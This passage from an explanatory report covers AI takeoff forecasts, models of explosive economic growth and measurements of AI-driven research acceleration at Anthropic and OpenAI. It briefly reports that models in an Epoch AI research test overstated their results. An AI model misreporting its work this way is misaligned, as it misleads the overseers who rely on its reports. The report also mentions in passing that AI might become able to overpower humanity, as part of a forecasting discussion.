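| Davidson (2023) | Algorithms, chips, investment | Human tasks (σ = 2/3), equipment, experimental compute | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks: median 3 years |
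| GATE (2025) | Algorithms, chips, investment | σ = 0.61 between tasks | Human-level AI in 2034 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Algorithms only | No human tasks; fixed chips lower r | After full automation: 3 years of progress in about 4 months |
| AI Futures Project (December 2025) | Algorithms; the supply of chips grows at a set pace | Research taste, experimental compute | Automated coder to superintelligence: under 1 year in 26% of runs, under 3 years in 43% |
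| Lifland and colleagues (August 2026) | The same | The same, plus training time | Somewhat longer |

The lengths in the last column cover different stretches of progress, so a shorter length doesn't necessarily mean a faster takeoff. A model that starts at full automation leaves out the years when people still slow the research down.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests how much of this detail is necessary. Its model has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. In the median simulation, AI does over 99% of AI research by late 2032, and in most simulations research output increases 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. METR's researcher concludes that AI could become extremely powerful in the 2030s even without the fully automated coding and superhuman taste that produce the AI Futures Project's fastest takeoffs.

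### From compute to tasks

All these forecasts need a rule for how much better AI must get before it can do a given share of the work, and nobody has measured one. Davidson's rule combines the assumed gap with the assumption that AI improves smoothly as effective compute grows. If AI improved in jumps, it could cross even a wide gap suddenly. Davidson put the chance of a large jump around the human level at about 6%. He left out training data, which could slow takeoff if it took a long time to gather.

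The AI Futures Project replaced the brain comparison with trends in what AI systems can do. This is an improvement, but the group still has to guess what level each trend must reach. It first used METR's time horizon. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August the group gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing the amount above 1 from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Replacing 20 with the full model's median of 32 adds only about three and a half months, so the date depends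 less on this end point than on the uncertain one for time horizons.

We can still infer little from uplift about work outside AI companies. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that the AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything as one more milestone in AI research. Many sceptics expect delays at this step, for example because companies need data from fields that AI researchers can't study on a computer, and faster AI research is no evidence against such delays.

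### Seeing where takeoff starts

In the full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson concedes that his measure is not straightforward to observe. To tell whether AI had reached his 20% mark, someone would have to list the cognitive tasks of the whole economy and judge whether each one met his conditions for "readily" automating it.

He also describes takeoff with measures that need no starting point, such as how quickly software and world output double as full automation approaches. In the median simulation, the doubling time for software falls from 2.9 years a decade before full automation to 0.2 years one year before it. Over the same period, the doubling time for world output falls from 21 years to about 8 months.

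The output figure is almost certainly too dramatic, because the model puts AI to work as soon as it can do a task. Davidson therefore distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from one in impact. Regulation, caution and the work of reorganising companies could spread the economic effects over many more years. He expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production, which face fewer regulations and don't depend on customers' trust. The feedback loop could then run at nearly full speed while the rest of the economy lagged, and AI might become able to overpower humanity before it had added $10 trillion a year to world output.

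Economic growth is easier to observe. The researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. But this test would measure the speed of a takeoff only after the fact, when it was too late to prepare.

### The 2023 forecasts in late 2026

Davidson's dates already look too late. His median for full automation of cognitive tasks was 2043, and his model had investment rising sharply around 2034. Alexander called the investment date far too conservative within months of its publication. Davidson also assumed that algorithms for training human-level AI doubled in efficiency every two and a half years, a 1.3-fold improvement each year. He deliberately chose this slow rate, although most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one to two years. Current estimates put the improvement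 at around threefold a year. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model with newer data on compute and algorithms moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

It is too early to check the estimate of a three-year takeoff. Leading AI companies earned roughly $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, a tiny fraction of the $10 trillion that AI at the 20% mark could add. But revenue measures what AI is doing rather than what it could readily do.

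Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, which gives a rough starting point for AI research. Davidson's median time for going from 20% to 100% automation of tasks in software and hardware research was 4.3 years. Counted from August 2026, that would put full automation at the end of 2030. The two measures match only loosely, because people still supervised Claude's work and Anthropic's figure covers one company.

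Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a much faster takeoff. In November 2026 they forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Full automation of AI research by the end of 2027 would take at most 17 months from August 2026, and fewer than one in ten of Davidson's simulations were that fast.

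The new forecast follows from an estimate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Selecting simulations this way is reasonable if only some of the model's inputs were wrong. But if its equations were wrong, the few matching runs are a poor guide to what comes next. The group had not yet worked out which was the case.

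In December 2025, the group's improved model forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, and to November 2027 in August. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the original scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's one-year takeoff would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation doesn't account for slower growth in chips and staff or for more help from AI.

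## From AI research to the whole economy

An AI company could automate its own research while hospitals, farms and building sites changed little, so faster AI progress does not necessarily lead to faster economic growth. Published estimates of AI's effect on growth range from adding less than 0.1 percentage points a year to producing infinite output within six years. The largest differences between estimates depend on whether they include a feedback loop.

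### Estimates that leave the loop out

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, by the economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), gives one of the lowest estimates, a productivity gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small gains across an economy. He multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI affected 5% of tasks and made them 13% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.65%.

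The formula leaves a lot of room for judgement. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) apply it with their own reading of the evidence and get about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. They also try a method that assumes AI will raise growth about as much as past technological revolutions did. *Miracle or Myth?*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, accounts for the likely pace of adoption and the links between industries. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) combine several estimates for the United States and expect gains to be up to 50% smaller in other large, rich economies.

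| Source | Method | Productivity growth added over the next decade, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Tasks affected × cost savings | Less than 0.1 |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | Task gains, adoption and links between industries | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Review of estimates for the United States | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's formula, other evidence | About 0.7 |
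| Aghion and Bunel | Comparison with past technological revolutions | 0.8 to 1.3 |

The usual method, which Haskel and Corrado call "task accounting", treats AI as a fixed improvement that makes certain tasks cheaper. The calculation does not include AI improving AI research or the extra output paying for more chips. That is reasonable for estimating what a given technology will do over ten years. But the estimate would be the same whether or not a feedback loop existed, so these low figures are not evidence against one.

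Adding the feedback loop can greatly change the estimated effect of automation. If AI takes over 13% of the work in every part of the economy and makes that work 30% cheaper, task accounting, which omits the loop, gives a one-time gain of at most 4%. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson et al., 2026) includes the loop, and in its model automating about 13% of tasks everywhere is enough to bring the economy to the threshold of explosive growth.

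### Labour that investment can buy

Investment can add machines but not people, so each additional machine adds less output than the last, and investment alone can't keep growth going. This limit weakens if machines can do people's work. Even without new ideas, more output then pays for chips to run more AI workers, which produce more output in turn.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how cheap AI labour would have to be for this loop alone to make output grow by 30% a year. They hold technology constant and assume that AI can do everything a worker does. Growth then exceeds 30% if

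cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests, and the cost covers the chips and electricity needed to match an average American worker.

At 2023 prices, about $15,000 would buy as much computation as the human brain performs, by one estimate. The economy would then have to invest 20% of its output, a normal rate for a Western country. But if the brain performs ten times as much computation, which is also plausible, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all of its output. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold difference in roughly eight years.

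The calculation leaves out the robot bodies that physical work would require, and a rush to buy chips would raise their price. It also assumes that software is as efficient as the brain. Still, it shows that explosive growth doesn't depend entirely on the returns to research, since the model includes no research.

### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson and colleagues combine the investment loop with loops in research. Their model has four parts: research on AI software, research on chips, all other research, and the production of goods and services. With their calibrated values, growth explodes if

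1·fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA + fY > 1

Each f is the share of people's tasks that AI takes over in one part of the economy: fS in software research, fH in chip research, fA in other research and fY in production. These shares count only work that would otherwise need people, so they aren't comparable with Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines did 81% of tasks by 2023.

The weights show how much further growth in AI labour follows when AI labour grows by 1%:

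- Software research increases by fS%. With returns to research of 1, software eventually becomes fS% more efficient, so the same chips do that much more work.
- Chip research increases by fH%. With returns of 5, computing power per dollar eventually rises by 5 × fH%.
- Other research increases by fA%. With returns of 0.32, this raises productivity by 0.32 × fA%. A more productive economy also builds more ordinary machines and buildings, which increases the gain in output to 0.53 × fA%. The 0.53 is 0.32 divided by labour's share of income, about 60%.
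- Production gets more labour directly, and output rises by fY% once the stock of ordinary machines and buildings has caught up.

The economy invests part of its output in chips, so higher output leads to more AI labour. If the four effects add up to more than 1%, each increase in AI labour leads to a larger one, and growth becomes explosive.

The figures for chips and for research in general come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who compared the progress of many industries with their research effort. As *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* explains, chip efficiency doubled about every 18 months while the research workforce grew a fifth as fast. That gives returns of 5, so doubling the total research effort makes chips about 32 times as efficient. The same doubling would raise productivity in the whole American economy by only about 25%.

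Two cases show what the condition requires:

| Part of the economy | Weight | 13% automated everywhere | All software research and 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 5 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Production | 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.98 | 1.33 |

Automating 13% of every part uniformly brings the total to about 1, the threshold. If AI did a quarter of software research, each of the other parts would need to be about 11.5% automated to reach it. Fully automating software research alone puts the economy exactly on the threshold, so in this calibration even slight automation elsewhere would push it past.

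In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating about 5 percentage points more would remove the limit on growth altogether. The summary also gives chip research about ten times the effect of production. The weights above give a ratio of five, and ten is closer to the ratio between chip research and other research.

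In the simulation, automating all software research and 5% of everything else leads to infinite output in about six years. Automating 15% of everything uniformly takes 16 years, and 20% takes nine. The 20% case has a higher total (1.51) than the six-year case (1.33) but takes longer, so the total determines whether growth explodes but not how soon. The six-year case is probably faster because it relies mostly on software, which can improve without new factories. When the total is only slightly above 1, the explosion can take many decades.

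### Why the threshold is so low

The most important assumption is that human tasks never cap output. Davidson and colleagues build this in by setting σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 1. If σ were 0.5, machines with unlimited output on 13% of tasks would raise the output of a fixed workforce by only 32%, even if everyone they replaced moved to the remaining tasks. The feedback loop would then fade unless automation kept spreading to more tasks.

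Davidson and colleagues agree that weak links are important, though fast enough automation can overcome them. Jones and Tonetti's path to high growth is slower, and could take generations, because they take weak links seriously.

Two assumptions in the simulations also make the explosion come sooner. All the automation arrives at once, whereas real companies would adopt it over years, and investment rates are very high. If people consumed most of the extra output, or if power stations and chip factories took years to build, the same level of automation would produce a slower acceleration.

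Chip research matters most when automation is uniform, because it supplies two thirds of the total. The estimate of 5 for its returns counts only chipmakers' own research, but they probably also benefited from research in other fields, such as optics and materials science. Counting that work would lower the returns, as would physical limits on improving chips. If the true figure were 2.5, uniform automation would have to reach about 20%.

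The six-year case depends more on software. Scale-dependent algorithms could plausibly halve Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the returns to software research, from 1.2 to 0.6. The total would then be 0.93, too low for growth to explode even with all software research automated. Reaching the threshold again would take about 6% automation elsewhere. The model's case for watching chip design and ordinary production is therefore more robust than its case for expecting a particular date.

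### Automating research or automating production?

Trammell and Korinek put more emphasis on production. They start with an economy in which machines can replace people completely:

Y = A·K + B·L

Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, A is what each machine produces in a year, and B is what each worker produces in a year. If machines can build machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose A is 0.5 and the economy uses half its output to build new machines. If no machines wear out, their number then grows by 25% a year, and output soon grows almost as fast. If research also raises A, growth keeps accelerating.

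Automating only research has a weaker effect in their main case. Production still needs people, so output is roughly proportional to technology times the number of workers. When technology doubles, the economy can fund only twice as much automated research. But with the returns of one third that Bloom and colleagues found, maintaining the same rate of progress takes eight times as much research if λ is 1. Growth therefore slows if the population is constant. If the population grows 1% a year, automating research raises long-run technology growth from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, far short of an explosion.

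The weights from Davidson and colleagues give the same result. Automating all general research gives a total of 0.53, and automating all production gives exactly 1. The two papers, both co-written by Korinek, differ mainly because Davidson and colleagues treat software and chips as separate fields with better returns than research in general.

Trammell and Korinek accept that these returns could make automated research explosive. They also give two reasons why automated research might have better returns than human research in any field. First, AI companies can run many copies of their best system, while expanding human research means recruiting less able people. Allowing for this decline in ability raises the estimated returns in the general economy from one third to about three fifths. Second, AI systems can be larger than a human brain. If a larger system is better at combining distant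 ideas, new ideas may not become harder to find as quickly.

But Trammell and Korinek also describe ways the acceleration could fail. Research might depend on experiments that must be done in sequence, so each additional researcher would help less. It might also need information from real economic activity, such as how customers use a product or how a machine wears out. Thousands of automated inventors could then run short of new information if the rest of the economy grew slowly.

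The remaining possible limit is profit. A company that invents a better process earns extra money from it only until a competitor invents something better. Suppose an invention costs $10 million and brings in $5 million a year. It pays for itself if it stays ahead for two years, but if rivals will overtake it within a year, nobody will want to fund it. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if profit is the main limit, automating research might not raise growth, and they cite a model in which partial automation lowers growth. The argument is probably weaker for AI companies, which can use an improvement to build their next model before anyone else has it.

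Even if automating research isn't enough by itself, it could still cause a large temporary acceleration. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, if software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is about the number of human researchers in the world, and the capacity has been doubling every ten months. If these virtual researchers worked on how to automate production, the limits on automated research would matter less, because the economy would move on to the stronger loop before the first one faded.

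In Trammell and Korinek's equations, growth becomes explosive once machines can replace people throughout production as well as research. This happens with any positive returns to research, however small, unless natural resources set a hard limit.

### Four objections and the replies

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to the claim that widespread automation would bring growth of 30% a year, and consider each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent such growth. Besides the difficulty of research, four of the objections are especially relevant to whether faster AI progress would spread to the wider economy.

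**Regulation.** Governments could restrict large training runs, forbid AI to do certain jobs or limit the data companies may use. These rules would be easier to enforce because leading models need huge data centres. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the enormous gains would tempt governments and companies to evade the rules, and that better algorithms would make capable AI cheaper to train and harder to control. They expect regulation to work much like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect and hasn't stopped proliferation.

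Their historical example is England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery from the 1780s to the 1840s. Smuggling defeated the bans, and England eventually repealed them. This shows how hard it is to keep a useful technology from other countries, but not that a government couldn't limit its use at home. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition has already led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The investment loop depends on building data centres, so such opposition could weaken the loop even without a national policy.

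**Physical limits.** The economy can't grow forever on a fixed amount of land and energy, but Trammell and Korinek point out that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the earth's surface. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, so they see room for output to grow about 100-fold even without using resources more efficiently. At 30% a year, this would take about 17 years.

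A milder resource limit would slow growth without stopping it. Trammell and Korinek consider a case where 5% of income always goes to natural resources, slightly more than now. If machines do everything else, long-run growth is the rate of technical progress divided by 0.05. Technical progress of 1% a year would give annual growth of 20%, compared with 1.5% when capital's share is one third and the number of workers is fixed. Growth of 20% would be enormous by historical standards, but finite and below the 30% mark.

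Even with unused sunlight and land, the economy might not be able to build solar farms and factories fast enough. China's economy has sustained growth of around 10% a year and occasionally reached 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu think that double the higher rate, or 30% a year, is plausible if AI helps with construction. But this is a guess about untested conditions, and construction delays could limit growth sooner than the supply of energy or land does.

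**Slow adoption.** If automation takes long enough, output can increase enormously without explosive growth. A 10,000-fold increase over 80 years means growth of 12% a year, while the same increase over 35 years means 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition from the first large economic effects to full automation could take at most about 30 to 40 years.

They add that growth would be uneven. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, automating 1% of them every year has little effect at first and a huge effect at the end, when it removes the last bottlenecks. A few decades of moderate growth could therefore still be followed by explosive growth. The reply only works if automation reaches the last tasks, which won't happen if companies or regulators keep people in some of them indefinitely.

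If customers value work because a person does it, no improvement in AI would automate it. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better, and they may also prefer human teachers, therapists or priests.

Erdil and Besiroglu answer with the formula for the ceiling on research, applied to the whole economy. If people insist on human work for a fraction f of tasks, perfect machines on all the others multiply output by

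(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks reserved for people | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 | 400 | 22,000 |
| 10% | 32 | 100 | 2,200 |
| 25% | 8 | 16 | 100 |

They consider 5% to 10% and a σ of 0.7 realistic. The formula gives the size of the increase but not its timing. Even in the least favourable case in the table, growth would be about 30% a year if the increase happened within eight years, but would average only 7% if it took thirty. A preference for human work and slow adoption could therefore prevent explosive growth together, even if neither would do so alone. The formula also assumes that people leave the automated jobs and are able to do the reserved ones, which is more plausible if the reserved jobs are for shop assistants than if they are for star chess players.

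Even if each objection to explosive growth is unlikely to be right, the chance that at least one is right can be large. If four independent objections each had a 15% chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance that at least one would do so is 48%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true total is lower than this kind of calculation suggests, because many of the objections depend on σ and so tend to be right or wrong together. If AI becomes able to do nearly all work, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50%. They consider an estimate below 20% unreasonable, but they also warn against being confident that explosive growth will happen.

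### Narrow and broad capabilities

All these calculations assume that the AI systems produced by faster research are also useful in ordinary jobs. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption by dividing AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The loop in AI research depends only on the narrow ones. AI could therefore improve rapidly at writing code, proving theorems and making training more efficient, but more slowly at running a clinic or managing a building site.

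For broad capabilities to accelerate, there has to be a further condition on how strongly better algorithms affect them. Suppose each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the amount of further improvement per year by 1.3%. Algorithms then improve at an accelerating percentage rate, because the figure is above 1. But suppose the same 1% gain also reduces the effect of later gains on broad capabilities by 0.4%. The figure for broad capabilities is

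1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9

so their growth rate falls while that of the algorithms rises.

This could happen because AI can easily practise on code and mathematics, where software checks the results. It may take years to find out whether a manager made a good decision, and much of the necessary information is never written down. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad ones. They think this could bring solutions to old mathematical problems and advances in computational chemistry, while messier work progresses slowly.

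In the condition from Davidson and colleagues, such a world might have fS at 1 and the other shares near zero. Software would be on the threshold of explosive growth, but output would barely change. Spending could then become a limit, because companies can increase their AI budgets several-fold a year only while those budgets are small compared with the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues list running "out of GDP" among the best arguments against acceleration.

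The division between the two kinds of ability is a simplification, and progress could spread from one to the other. An AI system optimizing only for research benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning on the job. That could remove the data shortage that had held AI back elsewhere. Broad capabilities might then improve suddenly after years of slow progress.

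Trammell and Korinek add that if research accelerates before production does, growth figures would look normal until shortly before the change. Earlier signs would have to come from AI research.

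## What measurements of 2025 and 2026 show

An AI company could run an experiment to measure how much research output rises with AI capability. It would give half of its research teams the newest model and the other half the previous one, keep the number of researchers and chips the same, and compare how much each half improved its algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider this effect the hardest part of the feedback loop to measure, and a randomised trial of this kind is among the data they want from AI companies. So far, companies have mostly published counts of code, success rates on single tasks, staff estimates and benchmark scores.

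### What code counts and success rates miss

Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, so this share can hardly rise further, even if the next model makes research twice as fast. The share also counts a line that a researcher specified in detail the same as one that Claude thought of.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone must therefore have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

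Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could at most double the number of experiments and the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that extra code can partly replace other work. If σ is 1, coding eight times as fast would raise code output 8-fold and research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8-fold.

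The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, but people may write a lot of code that adds little when writing it takes almost no effort. One reader of Kwa's argument described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the argument's conclusion.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August is closer to the input that growth models use, although the ratings behind it came from Anthropic's own models. If Claude did that work without any human help, and people did the rest as before, research could increase at most 1.5-fold with σ at 0.3 and 2.2-fold with σ at 0.61, according to the formula for the ceiling. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people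 made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. This can be consistent with the 26% estimate, because a project that a person leads can contain hundreds of small decisions that Claude makes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the company's agents, working unaided, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

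To see how such rates affect speed, suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to start from scratch if the attempt fails.

| Agent's success rate | Average human time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.8 hours | 1.1 times |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |

Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. If they give better models harder tasks, the success rate may not rise.

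Some of OpenAI's other figures are much larger. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reports the company's estimate that agents do three days of work for every day its researchers do. That does not make research four times as fast, because much of what the agents do may be work nobody would have paid a person to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says that overall progress will probably increase less than the amount of code or the number of experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

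In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested a larger piece of research by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

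This test covers only one problem, and the models had no human colleague to redirect them. Results on other parts of research are better. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

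### What people believe about their own speed

Surveys of researchers can cover AI's effect on their whole job, but people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. METR showed this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

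Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason for caution. METR (2026) reported in February that developers in a successor trial avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. One compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will understate AI's benefit.

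Self-reported gains have risen quickly. Technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey published in May 2026. Anthropic's staff reported gains of about 4 times with Mythos Preview, and by November some were informally reporting gains of about 12 times with internal models.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and judged that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing could have influenced the replies. A Redwood Research post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, also cast doubt on the fourfold figure and gave a low-confidence guess that employees were working about 1.55 times as fast.

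### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how quickly the models themselves improve. METR did this with data from inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage, and held about 15 interviews. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

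The data included models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could place such a model on the timeline by the day most employees got access to it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

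METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7. METR thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. AI mostly assisted human researchers, since it could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

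Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which one would need to calculate the strength of the loop. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check that finding either.

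METR has some independence from the company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies provide it with access and free use of their models. METR points out that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. This figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed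 that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the people doing the research. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

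In the earlier example, algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows fourfold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. Doubling the pace means two such years of progress in one, or 12 × 12 = 144-fold. If training compute still grows only fourfold, algorithms must improve 36-fold, which is about 3.3 times as fast as before on a log scale. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

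Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and σ is 1, labour must speed up by the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, so a gain of 2 to 3 times requires labour to be 4 to 9 times faster. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra raises the figure to perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, 12 times, but given the record of self-reports, the agreement may be a coincidence.

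The conversion from the survey figure to overall progress depends heavily on its assumptions. The Redwood Research post considers a reading of Anthropic's position in which overall progress would double only when the survey figure reached 40x, since the survey has no clear link to any particular kind of speed-up.

If METR is right about the cause, the result is also evidence about whether a shortage of experiments holds back automated research. With σ at 0.5 and experiments making up half of research costs, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, which is too little to make algorithms improve three times as fast. So either labour can replace experimental compute more easily than a σ of 0.5 implies, or AI has helped researchers get more out of each experiment. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of a σ near zero for large experiments would then be too pessimistic, at least for the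 kind of progress the index measures.

### Fifteen per cent a point

According to Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15% more productive.

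The comparison figure of 9% is measured from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold productivity gain over that period works out to about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). To reach the threshold, research would have had to become about 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

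Anthropic's staff now report a gain of that size, but with newer models. If those models scored 10 points higher than Opus 4.8, the average gain would still be only about 10% per point. An average can also understate the most recent gains, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is increasing.

The 9% is probably too high as an average, even if the fourfold gain is real, because it includes only labour. If experiments account for half of research effort and σ is 1, making people four times as productive only doubles research effort, a gain of about 4% per point.

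Spending offers another way to estimate the gain. Cunningham and colleagues show that if companies spend their money efficiently, the rise in research effort per point is

γ × (share of research spending that goes on running AI)

where γ (gamma) measures how much a one-point improvement is worth compared with running more copies of the same model. Older studies suggest a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. With the higher value, running AI researchers would have to take up half of all research spending to reach the threshold, and with the lower value even the whole budget would fall just short.

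Actual shares are secret, but OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or roughly $550,000 over a working year. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. If a company spends as much on running agents as on its researchers, and twice as much on experiments, agents take a quarter of the budget and each point adds 4% to 8%. This is a rough check, because list prices exceed OpenAI's own costs and the estimates of γ combine two studies of different tasks.

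### A doubled pace with growing staff and chips

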